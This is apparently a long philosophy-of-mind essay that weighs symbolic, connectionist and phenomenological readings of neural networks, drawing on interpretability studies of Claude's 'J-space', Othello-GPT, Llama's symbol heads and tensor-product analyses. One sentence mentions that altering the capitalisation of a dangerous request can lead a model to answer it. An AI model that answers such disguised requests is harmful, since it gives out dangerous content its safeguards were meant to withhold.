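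Swapping the hidden step ("spider") worked only in earlier layers than swapping the answer ("8"), with a gap of about 17% of the network's depth, as one would expect if the model worked out the animal first and the number of legs afterwards. If the "spider" direction simply contained a bit of "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

Another worry is that any direction related to spiders would have had the same effect. To check this, the researchers found directions for concepts without using the lens, split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, and swapped the parts separately.

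| Task | Measure of success | Lens direction | Part inside J-space | Part outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think of an item, such as a sport, and name it | New item among the top five answers | 88% | 59% | 5% |
| Answer a question with a hidden step | New answer comes first | 60% | 61% | 28% |

The part inside the J-space was much smaller, accounting for only 6–7% of the variation in the first task and roughly 10–15% in the second. Even the 28% fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the change from spreading back into the J-space.

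They also found that different processes use the same state. Replacing "France" with "China" in that state changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 did at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers, perhaps because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or because the lens's directions for them are inaccurate.

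When the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", it said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. After the researchers removed the ten most active directions at every token, the model still answered multiple-choice questions and judged the tone of a text about as well as before, but the strongest version of the removal reduced its accuracy on questions with a hidden step to nearly zero. It did much better at mathematics problems if it could write out the steps.

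The study's title refers to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to the theory, the brain consists of many specialised processes that run side by side without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all these processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues think the J-space plays a similar role in Claude, but take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

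Anthropic invited several experts to respond. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Patrick Butlin and colleagues accept that the model has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with. They are less sure that these representations form a single system. The lens selects directions that influence the model's later output, so these directions should have unusually large effects even if each works in a different way.

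Nanda was persuaded that the model stores intermediate results in such a space, and with two colleagues repeated parts of the study on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. They report in the *External commentary* that several experiments worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic did not, perhaps because of mistakes or because the model was weaker. For questions with a hidden step, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. The model may have combined a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" to get Paris, without first identifying France. In Claude, the order of the layers is evidence against that explanation, but other models may reason through intermediate steps less than their answers suggest.

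### How similar it is to the brain's workspace

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped turn Baars's idea into a theory about neurons, call the study a landmark and, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, agree with most of the parallels it draws. The J-space holds what the model can report, its capacity is limited, many circuits read from it, and deliberate reasoning depends on it while routine processing does not. They find it especially interesting that nobody designed the J-space. Perhaps any system that has to reason in several steps and reuse its results tends to develop a workspace.

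Dehaene and Naccache also list differences between Claude and the brain. In the brain, a stimulus strong enough to reach awareness sets off a sudden burst of activity, called ignition, while the response to a weaker stimulus soon fades. In their first draft, they objected that the study hadn't shown anything like this. Gurnee and colleagues then fed Claude mixtures of two country names. In early layers the activations reflected the proportions of the mixture, but from a little over a third of the way through the network they settled close to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as partial evidence.

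The model had 25 active concepts, far more than the three or four things people can hold in mind, but many of the 25 were near-synonyms or members of the same category. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time, and only one or two in any single layer.

The remaining differences are harder to dismiss. Dehaene and Naccache expect the brain to have dedicated workspace neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the network. Loops of activity sustain a thought in the brain, but a transformer passes information through its layers once per token. Later layers and later tokens may partly make up for the lack of loops. Claude also has no body, and a conversation does not change its weights, so it forms no lasting memories of its own past.

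These differences matter a great deal to the question of whether Claude is conscious, but much less to the weak claim, because a system's internal state can represent spiders even if the system has no long axons or body.

### Representations for the scientist

Beckmann and colleagues would doubt that the experiments concern representation at all. They published their objection in 2023, before the workspace study, and aimed it at engineers who use the activations of a late layer as input for another task and call them "representations" because this works. In their view, this success shows only that the activations contain something useful. The engineer decides what to use them for, so they are representations for the engineer and not for the network. They also correspond to one particular image and not to a general property, and nobody can fully reconstruct the image from them. Even when a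 layer responds to something recognisable, such as edges, the pattern may stand for edges only to the observer.

The last point is serious, because a probe's report on a tile could be like a thermometer reading, which needs someone to read it. But a thermostat needs no reader, because its own mechanism responds to the temperature of the strip. Interventions can distinguish the two cases. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* compares a passive record to a scoreboard, which one can change without affecting the game. When the researchers replaced "soccer" with "rugby" in the J-space, Claude reported that it had been thinking of rugby, so the J-space affected the report and was not just a passive record.

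The Spanish passage is even better evidence, because the model relied on a representation of the language in one task but not in another, a difference that probes cannot detect. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens readings about equally often whether the model had to name the language or simply continue the text. The model's answer depended on this representation when it named the language, but it could continue the text in Spanish without it. In the continuation task, the representation was therefore one only for the researchers, who could read it, much as Beckmann and colleagues suspected.

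The other points are weaker. The "spider" direction is averaged over a thousand texts, so it is general, unlike the activations for one image. Something can also represent a spider without allowing anyone to reconstruct one from it, as the word "spider" does.

An intervention can't show that the state stands for spiders and not just for the word "spider", because every direction the lens finds is by definition a tendency to produce a token. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) requires a system's operations to be sensitive to what a state is about, and not merely to its position among other states. A sceptic could say that the swap from "France" to "China" changed only the state's position in a web of associations between words. But a follower of Fodor can hardly insist on this requirement, because in Fodor's theory the rules respond to the form of a symbol and never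 directly to its meaning. If that is enough for Fodor's symbols, it should be enough for a network's states, provided that their forms track the right things. In Othello-GPT they clearly do, since there is a definite board for them to be right or wrong about.

### How far the evidence for symbols goes

The strong claim needs states that are discrete and that the network can recombine. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, make the most direct case for it. They studied how Llama 3 70B picks up an abstract rule from examples. Suppose a prompt contains these rows:

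dog, lamp, dog

pen, moon, pen

cup, rain, …

The missing word is "cup", because every row has the form ABA. The words themselves are no help, since each row uses new ones. Yang and colleagues identified three kinds of attention head (the parallel parts of an attention layer) that solve such problems in sequence:

1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* replace words with variables according to how the words are related. The third word of the first row becomes A because it repeats the first word.
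2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* continue the pattern of variables. After ABA, ABA and AB, the next variable is A.
3. In late layers, *retrieval heads* look up what A stands for in the current row and produce "cup".

This looks a lot like what Fodor had in mind. The middle step operates on A and B regardless of which words they stand for, just as the rule for "P and Q" works for any P and Q. Yang and colleagues think the result points towards a resolution of the long debate between symbolic and neural network approaches, with networks reasoning using symbolic mechanisms they have learned.

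A follow-up study, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), reports that transformers trained from scratch on such a task also develop symbol abstraction heads, so the finding is not limited to one large model. However, these networks apply the rule to the new row through a rotation, a smooth geometric operation on lists of numbers that a connectionist could describe without mentioning symbols. In rows like those above, A also always stands for the first word and B for the second, so the variable A could equally well be described as "the word in first place". And a pattern of three items is much simpler than a language in which symbols combine into sentences of any length.

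The workspace study gives some support to discreteness. Claude's activations settled on one country when the input was a mixture of two. Dehaene and Naccache were intrigued that readings of the J-space are "spiky", with a few very strong values among many weak ones. They would expect this pattern from a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols, as they believe the human brain does.

The evidence is weakest for recombination. Gurnee and colleagues concede that their lens treats the workspace as a loose collection of concepts. A reading that contains "dog", "man" and "bite" does not show who bit whom, a distinction that a language of thought has to make. The model can make it, in the sense that it correctly answers questions about such sentences. It may have one state for a dog that acts and another for a dog that is acted on, as Butlin and colleagues suggest, or some other structure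 that the lens cannot detect.

The evidence therefore supports the weak claim, at least for the Othello board and for many of the hidden steps in Claude's answers. These states carry information that the networks use, and changing the states causes predictable errors. The evidence supports the strong claim only for particular mechanisms, such as the heads that Yang and colleagues found. An experiment that switched the biter and the bitten while keeping the same three concepts active would test the strong claim better than replacing one concept with another.

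## Evidence for the connectionist reading

Connectionists can accept that a network often behaves as if it applied rules to symbols, but they deny that such a description is exact. If they are right, descriptions of this kind should work well in many cases and fail in others, and only the weights and activations will explain where they fail.

### The level of exact description

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in 1958 as a model of how the brain stores information. He contrasted two views of memory. In one, the brain keeps a coded record of each stimulus, and anyone who knew the code could in principle recover the stimulus. In the other, which Rosenblatt preferred, there may be no such record, and experience only changes connections so that some responses become more likely.

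In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland applied this approach to grammar, with a network that turns English verbs into the past tense. Young children often say "went" correctly, then start to say "goed" or "wented", and later go back to "went". If a child has learned a separate rule that the past tense of "go" is "went", it is unclear why the child would lose it. In the network, knowledge about "go" shares weights with knowledge about other verbs, so learning new verbs can disrupt what the network has learned about "go".

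In a much simplified version, the score for adding "-ed" is the sum of a weight shared by all verbs and a weight for the particular verb. The ending appears when the score is above zero.

| Stage | Shared weight | Weight for "go" | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few verbs, mostly irregular | −1 | 0 | −1 | went |
| Many regular verbs added | 2 | −1 | 1 | goed |
| More practice | 2 | −3 | −1 | went |

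No rule appears or disappears in the network at any stage. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected in 1988 that the network began making mistakes on verbs it had previously got right because Rumelhart and McClelland abruptly enlarged its training set from 10 verbs to 420, most of them regular, and that children's experience doesn't change so suddenly. The model therefore shows that a system without explicit rules can go through the three stages, but not that children go through them for the same reason.

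Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, turned this way of thinking into an explicit hypothesis about intuition, such as a native speaker's grasp of grammar, as opposed to a beginner's conscious rule-following. Smolensky proposes that the intuitive part of the mind is a network whose weights contain its knowledge. The concepts people consciously use correspond to patterns of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. A complete, formal and precise description of the network is generally feasible only in terms of units, not concepts.

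Smolensky compares symbolic models to classical mechanics, which is a good approximation for large objects, and connectionist models to quantum mechanics. The comparison rules out the popular compromise that networks are just unusual hardware for running symbolic programs. A programmer can predict exactly what a program will do without knowing anything about transistors. If the same were true of networks, Smolensky writes, it would be "a genuine defeat" for connectionism.

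The hypothesis could also explain why networks are opaque, apart from their size. If it is correct, people fail to find an exact account of a network in familiar concepts because none exists. The hypothesis can't be true of every network, since "h1 counts the inputs that are on" exactly describes part of the exclusive-or network. But Smolensky was writing about complex intuitive tasks, so large language models are a better test than that network.

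GPT-4's counting is some evidence for the connectionist reading. A program that followed a rule for counting would do as well on a list of 29 letters as on a list of 30, but GPT-4 did far worse with 29. Smolensky describes connections as "soft constraints", meaning that any one of them can be overridden by the others. On this view, what the model has learned about the letters in front of it competes with what it has learned about which numbers people usually write.

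Newer models can follow rules much more reliably when they write out their steps, and Smolensky anticipated something like this. He argued that a network that had mastered language could store rules as sentences and apply them one at a time. He imagined such a system writing a mathematical proof, using intuition to suggest steps and rule-following to check them. So a model whose written reasoning is flawless may still produce each step by a process that no rule describes exactly.

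Cammarata's claim that about 90% of neurons have one main job only partly contradicts the idea that each unit takes part in many patterns, because Smolensky expected units to have meanings, though finer ones than everyday concepts. For example, one feature in the past-tense network was "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". The 90% figure includes neurons that fit this expectation well, such as one for the V shape that cat faces share with car fronts, and neurons that don't, such as one for the *Titanic*.

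### A network trained on sixteen propositions

If knowledge lies in weights that many concepts share, it is hard to say where in a network any one belief is stored. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that in some networks there is no fact about where a particular belief is stored.

The argument begins with two common-sense assumptions about beliefs. The first is that a person can lose a single belief and keep the rest. Henry, for example, might wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. The second is that a belief can influence a person's thinking on one occasion and not on another. Inspector Clouseau believes that the hotel where the butler claims to have slept is closed, and that the train the butler claims to have taken is not running. Either belief could lead him to conclude that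 the butler is lying, and common sense assumes that there is a fact about which one did.

Ramsey and his colleagues then trained a network to classify 16 propositions as true or false. Ten were true and six were false. The network had 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit, with 68 weights and 5 biases. Eight of the input units encoded the animal in each proposition, and the other eight encoded the property.

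| Proposition | Animal | Property | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | True |
| Fish have gills | 11110000 | 00000011 | True |
| Fish have legs | 11110000 | 00111100 | False |
| Fish have eggs (added later) | 11110000 | 11001000 | True |

After training, the network's output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. It also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not among the 16 training propositions.

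The researchers trained a second network in the same way on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Many of its weights differed from those of the first, and the researchers could not match the differences to the new proposition. They concluded that no part of either network is the belief that dogs have fur. The coding helps to explain why, since the fifth property unit is on for fur, fleas, legs and fins, so every weight leading from it affects 10 of the 16 propositions.

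They also argued that connectionist theory can describe nothing common to all the networks that store "Dogs have fur", although psychologists treat the people who believe it as a natural group. They said that if human memory works like these networks, beliefs as people ordinarily understand them do not exist, just as phlogiston does not. They took no position on whether human memory works this way.

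In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan replies that failing to vindicate common sense is different from refuting it. Quantum physics does not vindicate our ordinary idea of tables and chairs, but that does not mean there are none. Similarly, "believes that dogs have fur" might be true of a whole network without referring to any part of it.

Another reply uses the codes in the table. The first two property units are off in all 16 original propositions, so the eight weights leading from them to the hidden units have no effect on the first network's answers. Someone could set these weights by hand so that "Fish have eggs" gives each hidden unit exactly the same sum as "Fish have gills", which the network already accepts. The network would then accept the new proposition too, and its 16 old answers would stay exactly the same. Restoring the eight weights would remove the new answer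 without changing the old ones, much as Henry forgot about his keys but kept his other beliefs.

The example doesn't show that the second network stored the proposition this tidily, and it probably didn't, since backpropagation adjusted all the relevant weights together. The eight weights also wouldn't be quite the belief that fish have eggs, because they would make the network treat eggs just like gills and so reject "Cats have eggs" too. But the example does show that a network of this design can gain and lose one answer separately, so whether trained networks ever store propositions separately is a question for experiment. Ramsey and colleagues concede that discovering a hidden, separate encoding would seriously undermine their argument, though they think it is up to critics to find one.

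Some critics suggested that the belief is the pattern of activations over the four hidden units when the network receives the proposition. Ramsey and colleagues answered that beliefs last for years, while an activation pattern disappears as soon as the next input arrives. A tendency to produce the pattern does last, but they saw no way for one such tendency to contribute to an inference while another did not.

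That last point looks weaker today. Their network judged one proposition at a time and never drew a conclusion from several, so Clouseau's question could not arise. It can arise for Claude, and interventions like swapping "spider" for "ant" could help show which of two facts the model used. But a swap changes only the model's activations, so it can't show whether the weights store the knowledge that spiders have eight legs in a separate place.

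Findings from networks of that period also may not generalise. Buckner's survey *Deep Learning* describes those networks as shallow and uniform, with every unit connected to every unit in the next layer. Later networks for recognising images may have 250 layers and much sparser connections, and some training methods concentrate each feature in fewer units. How widely a network spreads its information depends partly on its architecture and training.

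### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Cognitivists can easily explain this, because they hold that both thoughts consist of the same symbols in different places. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that connectionists have no good explanation. If a network's states lack this symbolic structure, the network could learn one thought without the other, and connectionists can't explain why people don't. If its states do have the structure, the network merely implements a symbol system, and psychologists can study the symbols without studying the network.

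Smolensky replied that the argument applies only to networks in which single units stand for whole concepts. With distributed patterns, a thought can have parts that are not symbols. His example came from Pylyshyn, who had suggested finding a network's representation of coffee by subtracting "cup without coffee" from "cup with coffee". If the units stand for features such as "hot liquid", "burnt odour" and "brown liquid touching porcelain", the subtraction leaves a pattern that represents coffee, but only coffee in a cup. Starting from a can of coffee or a man with coffee would leave a different pattern. The patterns are similar enough for the network to process them alike in most respects, but no single pattern is *the* symbol for coffee.

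This shows how a pattern can have parts, but not how it can tell the lover from the loved. In 1990 Smolensky proposed a method for that, the tensor product. Each name gets a list of numbers, and so does each role:

John = (1, 2), Mary = (3, 1)

lover = (1, 1), loved = (1, −1)

Simply adding the names gives (4, 3) whoever loves whom. A tensor product instead multiplies every number in the name by every number in the role:

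John as lover: (1·1, 1·1, 2·1, 2·1) = (1, 1, 2, 2)

Mary as loved: (3·1, 3·(−1), 1·1, 1·(−1)) = (3, −3, 1, −1)

The sum of the two lists represents the whole thought.

| Thought | Activations of four units |
|---|---|
| John loves Mary | 4, −2, 3, 1 |
| Mary loves John | 4, 2, 3, −1 |

(This example omits the verb, which would need its own role, to keep the lists short.) The network can recover either name with ordinary weights. To find the lover in the first row, it adds 4 and −2, then 3 and 1, and halves each sum to get (1, 2), which is John. The same steps applied to the second row give (3, 1), which is Mary. To find who is loved, it subtracts the second number in each pair from the first instead of adding them.

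None of the four units stands for John or for Mary, because each unit's activation depends on both names, somewhat as features share neurons in superposition. But a network that can build the first pattern already has all the lists and operations it needs to build the second, so if it can think one thought, it can also think the other.

In 1990 Fodor and Brian McLaughlin raised two objections. The written sentence "John loves Mary" contains the word "John", but the list that encodes the sentence, (4, −2, 3, 1), does not contain the list for "John", (1, 2), and they doubted that an absent part could cause anything. They also pointed out that networks don't have to use tensor products, so the systematic character of thought would still be an accident.

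The first objection is not very convincing. A later layer can compute (1, 2) from the four activations, and what it does next will depend on the result. The second objection is stronger, because in 1990 a designer could build tensor products into a network, but there was little reason to expect training to produce them.

### What symbols are still needed for

In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) review the abilities once cited as evidence for symbols in the mind and find that neural networks now have them to a considerable degree. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a 2019 model, had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. Language models can also combine ideas that probably never occurred together in training, for example in a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes.

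Networks still have lapses that a symbol system would not have. For example, changing the capitalisation of a dangerous request can lead a model to answer it. But people are not perfectly systematic either. Both people and language models judge the logic of an argument less accurately when their knowledge of the world interferes.

Griffiths and colleagues conclude that such abilities no longer show that human thinking uses symbols at Marr's algorithmic level. They think symbols are still needed at the computational level, which describes the problem to be solved. To explain why a language model chooses a plural verb, one has to mention grammar, because the text it learned from mostly obeys it, but the model need not contain the rules of grammar. The networks that behave systematically have all learned from the products of symbolic systems, such as language, computer code and mathematics.

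This division of labour is sensible and is compatible with Smolensky's hypothesis at the algorithmic level, but it does not establish that hypothesis. If a symbol system and a network without symbols can behave alike, good behaviour is not evidence for or against symbols. Griffiths and colleagues accept this, and say that a deeper understanding of how networks produce the behaviour could still support a symbolic account.

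### Tensor products in trained networks

Tom McCoy, who co-wrote that article, then worked with Smolensky and others on *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos et al., 2026), which tested whether ordinary networks arrive at tensor products without anyone building them in.

One of their examples is a network that reverses lists of letters. Its first half, the encoder, turns the input into a list of activations, and its second half, the decoder, produces the reversed list from them. The researchers fitted an equation to the encoder's activations. The equation computes a tensor product of letters and positions, then applies a linear transformation. They then gave the decoder the equation's result in place of the real activations to see whether the decoder still produced the right output.

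Across three types of small network and seven language models, behaviour changed little or not at all. The equation also worked for new combinations. For example, it could encode sentences with "scientist" as the subject even when the researchers had fitted it without any such sentences.

In another test, the researchers gave the network the sentence "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" and changed the role of "clever" from describing the subject to describing the object. The network then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This comes close to the experiment needed for the strong cognitivist claim, in which the concepts stay the same and only their arrangement changes.

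The results answer Fodor and McLaughlin's second objection fairly well, because training did produce something like tensor products. A flexible enough map can match any algorithm to any network, but this problem affects these results less than most, because the map here is linear and a lookup table would not have worked for "scientist" in a new role.

It is harder to say which side of the dilemma these results support. McCoy and colleagues present them as evidence that networks implicitly contain symbolic structure, as a cognitivist would hope. But the equation is an approximation, and Smolensky's 1988 hypothesis already allowed for good symbolic approximations. The experiment with the letters also replaced only the encoder and left the decoder as an ordinary network, so its result concerns the form of the network's states and does not show that rules govern what the network does with them.

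The coffee example suggests where to look for a difference. In a tensor product, "coffee" contributes the same list of numbers whether it comes with a cup or a can, and only its role can alter the result. Smolensky's earlier account predicts that the list itself changes with context. If the part of the activations that the equation does not capture is noise, then the symbolic description is effectively exact, and connectionism is defeated in the way Smolensky described. If that part systematically affects what the network does, he was right to call the symbols an approximation.

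### Networks as theories

Some psychologists doubted that a network could explain anything, even if it imitated people well. McCloskey (1991), in *Networks and Theories*, argued that connectionist networks are neither theories of human cognition nor simulations of theories, though they may help researchers develop theories. A researcher who trains a network to read words aloud may understand how it does so no better than how people do. McCloskey compared networks to animal models in medicine, which are useful because researchers can experiment on them, not because they are explanations in themselves.

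This is the problem of opacity, stated when networks had only a few layers. Connectionists were aware of it too. Smolensky admitted that their models were "quite difficult to analyze" for general properties, and noted that a network's equations describe how its units interact but not how its patterns do. The analyst has to work out how the patterns interact, usually only approximately.

McCloskey's point limits what connectionists can claim. "The overall pattern of activations produces the behaviour" is true of every network, so it doesn't explain the behaviour of any particular one. To explain why the past-tense network relapsed, we have to describe how regular verbs strengthened the connections for "-ed" until they overwhelmed the ones for "went". That description is a theory that people had to extract from the network. Connectionists would lose such explanations if they rejected every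 description above the level of units, which Smolensky never proposed.

### Distributed representations

Fodor and Pylyshyn, who had every reason to stress the differences between cognitivists and connectionists, wrote that both sides accept mental states that represent things, and that only cognitivists are committed to a language of thought. Their account differs from the common summary that cognitivists believe in representations and connectionists don't. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, connectionists of the late twentieth century hoped to replace formal rules and *sentence-like* representations. Smolensky writes that networks which train their hidden units learn representations of their domain. The 1986 article on backpropagation by Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams is titled *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*.

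The two sides mostly disagree about what form representations take. Fodor thinks they are discrete symbols that keep their identity when they move from one thought to another, while Smolensky thinks they are patterns that overlap, come in degrees and vary with context. Both sides accept the weak claim from the previous section, that networks have internal states that stand for things and use them as representations. The experiments on Othello-GPT and on Claude's hidden steps therefore support the views of most connectionists as much as those of cognitivists.

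Beckmann and colleagues draw on a different account of connectionism, from *The Embodied Mind* (1991). In that book, Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch describe connectionism as the view that cognition is the emergence of global states in a network of simple parts, and that the network works properly when those states solve a task. Beckmann and colleagues argue that the original connectionists saw a network's activations only as emerging states, and required only that these states solve the task. On this reading, engineers who speak of a network's learned representations are importing an idea from cognitivism.

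The portrait is accurate about emergence, but it fits Rosenblatt, who thought that the brain might keep no record of a stimulus, much better than it fits Smolensky or the 1986 article. Varela, Thompson and Rosch themselves say that connectionists understand representation as a correspondence between a network's global state and properties of the world. An engineer who calls a layer's activations a representation is therefore using connectionist vocabulary, and needs no symbols to justify it. Beckmann and colleagues object that such representations exist only for the engineer, but this applies to overlapping patterns as much as to symbols, so it is an objection to most connectionists as well.

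## First-person description and the phenomenological reading

Beckmann and colleagues reject both the symbols of cognitivists and the overlapping representations that most connectionists accept, and instead describe trained networks in terms taken from phenomenology. *An Alternative to Cognitivism* compares what networks do with what people experience when they see, imagine or use a word. Its evidence about experience comes from careful description, and it is not obvious that such descriptions can reveal anything about a network.

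### Husserl and Merleau-Ponty

In everyday life, people assume that the world consists of separate objects that exist whether or not anyone perceives them. Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology in the early twentieth century, proposed suspending this assumption, a step he called the *epoché*. A philosopher who takes this step describes how things appear and leaves open whether anything lies behind the appearance. For instance, a cup on a table shows only its front but looks like a solid thing with a back, and this description is correct even if the cup is a hallucination.

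Husserl also asked why the cup seems to have a back. As the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus explains in *Intelligence without representation* (2002), Husserl's answer was that, by association, the front reminds us of similar things we have seen, so we expect a similar back. Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a French phenomenologist of the next generation, objected that things resemble each other in too many ways. A white cup is like snow in colour and like a bucket in shape. It brings back memories of other cups only if we already see it as a cup, which is part of what the memories were supposed to explain.

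Merleau-Ponty's own explanation was habit. His best-known example, from 1945, is a blind man's cane. Once the man is used to the cane, he feels the kerb directly at its tip. Merleau-Ponty opposed the view that the man infers the cane's position from the pressure on his hand, and then the object's shape from the cane's position. A beginner may do something like this. But past practice has changed what the experienced user perceives, so he does not consult it. Merleau-Ponty called this process sedimentation, because experiences settle into a habit like particles at the bottom of a liquid and can no longer be looked up separately.

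A cognitivist can reply that the man still makes both inferences, only unconsciously. A description of his experience cannot rule this out, since it covers only what he is aware of. In *Representation and deliberate action*, Shaun Gallagher distinguishes two extremes in theories of representation. At one extreme, people are conscious of a representation that stands between them and the world, a view that Merleau-Ponty and Dreyfus reject. At the other, cognitive scientists call patterns of brain activity representations. First-person description is good evidence about conscious representations, but conclusions about patterns of brain activity need a further argument.

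### Dreyfus on skill

Dreyfus tried to supply that argument. He claimed that learning and skilful action need neither mental representations nor brain states that one could interpret as statements about the world. He began with how an adult learns a skill, such as driving, from an instructor.

| Stage | What the driver does |
|---|---|
| Novice | Follows rules about features anyone can recognise, such as shifting to second gear at ten miles an hour |
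| Advanced beginner | Also uses cues learned from examples, such as the sound of a racing engine |
| Competent | Weighs speed, road surface and urgency on a bend, and concludes that the car is going too fast |
| Proficient | Sees immediately that the car is going too fast, then decides whether to brake or ease off |
| Expert | Slows down by the right amount without deciding anything |

On this account, people rely on rules in the early stages of learning. Dreyfus thought that experts come to distinguish more and more kinds of situation, each of which prompts the right response, whereas a cognitivist would expect them to apply the same rules faster, or to apply better ones. He cited an estimate that a chess master can distinguish roughly 50,000 types of position. Excellent players also play almost as well with only five to ten seconds a move, which leaves hardly any time for analysis.

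Neural networks seemed to show how this could work. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart wrote that their 1986 model of skill "cried out for connectionist implementation". Suppose a unit has one weight for speed and one for how wet the road is, both starting at 0. Whenever the driver should have braked, a simple learning rule adds the current inputs to the weights. An occasion with speed 3 and wetness 1, followed by one with speed 2 and wetness 2, leaves weights of 5 and 3. Inputs of 4 and 1, then 1 and 2, would leave the same weights. The driver's actual experiences therefore affect every later response, but nobody could recover them from the weights. Dreyfus concluded that the past can guide perception and action without the brain storing specific memories.

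In 2007 he applied the idea to finding one's way around a city. He argued that what people have learned is "sedimented" in how the city looks to them, so they need no internal map. He had already connected skill and perception in *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment*, where embodied skills determine how things "show up for us as requiring our responses".

This argument establishes less than Dreyfus wanted. A network can represent the present situation without keeping a record of past ones. Othello-GPT has no list of the 20 million games it learned from, but its activations encode the current board, and editing them changes its moves. Similarly, the expert driver may have forgotten every bend and still have a brain state that represents "too fast".

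Language models also sometimes memorise passages of their training text word for word, according to evidence reviewed in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025). In one study it describes, Merullo and colleagues (2025) sorted a model's components by how much small changes to them raised its average loss over many inputs. Removing the components that mattered least on average suppressed word-for-word recitation but largely preserved logical reasoning. So some experiences settle into general skill, as Merleau-Ponty's metaphor suggests, while others remain closer to separate records, which researchers can partly remove without destroying the skill.

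### Three sources and a comparison

Beckmann and colleagues admire Dreyfus's argument but object to its step from experience to the brain. The brain is one of the external objects about which Husserl suspended judgement, so a phenomenologist who relies on it has given up that suspension, the *epoché*. They propose *computational phenomenology*, a method that keeps the *epoché*.

One account distinguishes three "sources" of knowledge about cognition: measurements of the brain and body, descriptions of experience, and computational models. Each source is a set of methods that yields its own kind of data, not a level of reality. Researchers used to use computational models mainly to formalise findings from the other two sources. Now that they can train models, a model may solve a task in a way nobody anticipated, which gives them something new to study.

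The method leaves the brain aside and compares the other two sources directly. It has three steps:

1. Start from experience as one lives it.
2. Pick out one cognitive process, such as recognising that a picture is upside down, and describe the habit behind it.
3. Compare this habit with how a trained network performs a similar task.

Two related approaches connect phenomenology with mathematics. Francisco Varela proposed *neurophenomenology* in 1996, and Maxwell Ramstead and colleagues introduced their own version of computational phenomenology in 2022.

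| Approach | What it connects | Role of the computational model |
|---|---|---|
| Varela's neurophenomenology | Descriptions of experience and measurements of the body and brain, each constraining the other | Neutral ground between the two |
| Ramstead and colleagues | Descriptions of experience and a mathematical model of their structure | Researchers design it to explain the descriptions |
| Beckmann and colleagues | Descriptions of experience and trained networks | Researchers train it on a task and then look for similarities |

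Ramstead and colleagues build models to fit descriptions of experience, so the models should resemble those descriptions. A close resemblance would be more surprising in a network that engineers trained for other purposes.

### Upside-down faces and tilted rooms

The main case is Merleau-Ponty's observation that a face seen upside down for a while becomes "monstrous", with moving eyeballs where the mouth should be. In his terms, people lack a good *grip* on inverted faces because they have hardly ever dealt with them. Beckmann and colleagues compare this to a network that was trained only on upright faces and fails on inverted ones. They argue that a system which translated its input into symbols could instantly reverse the rotation.

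It is doubtful that a network's failure to recognize rotated faces reveals what form its knowledge takes. A symbolic program can undo a rotation only if it has a rule for doing so, and a program written for upright faces might not have one. Engineers can also train a network on rotated faces. The failure shows a gap in what the network learned.

The other example comes from an experiment by the psychologist Max Wertheimer. A person looks at a room through a mirror that tilts it by 45 degrees. At first everything looks slanted, but after a few minutes the room suddenly looks upright. According to Merleau-Ponty, this happens when the person begins to inhabit the reflected room, with the arms and legs needed to open its cupboard or sit at its table. Objects, particularly faces, anchor the new orientation.

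Beckmann and colleagues see a similar "trick" in RotNet, a 2018 network that learned to tell whether a photograph had been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Activation maps laid over the photographs show that RotNet responds strongly to faces. DeepFace, which identifies people, likewise has high activations around the eyes and mouth.

The resemblance is real but easy to explain. Faces in photographs are nearly always upright, so almost any system that has to detect rotation will benefit from using them. An activation map also shows where a network responds, but not what it does with the information. The two tasks differ in an important way too, because Wertheimer's subject adjusts until the tilted room looks upright, while RotNet only identifies the angle. RotNet cannot act in the room, and its weights stay the same however long it is shown the image.

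### Imagination and words

Imagination looks like a harder case for anyone who rejects stored representations. If I picture an absent friend, it seems I must be retrieving something. David Hume thought that mental images were faint copies of past perceptions. Jean-Paul Sartre replied that an image is an act, a particular way of being conscious of the friend, rather than a thing inside consciousness.

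Beckmann and colleagues propose that this act reuses the habits of perception, and illustrate it with a technique called DeepDream. Ordinary training changes a network's weights to suit its images. DeepDream keeps the weights of a trained image classifier and changes the image, starting for example from random noise, to raise the score of a chosen label:

new pixel value = old value + step size × (effect of that pixel on the score)

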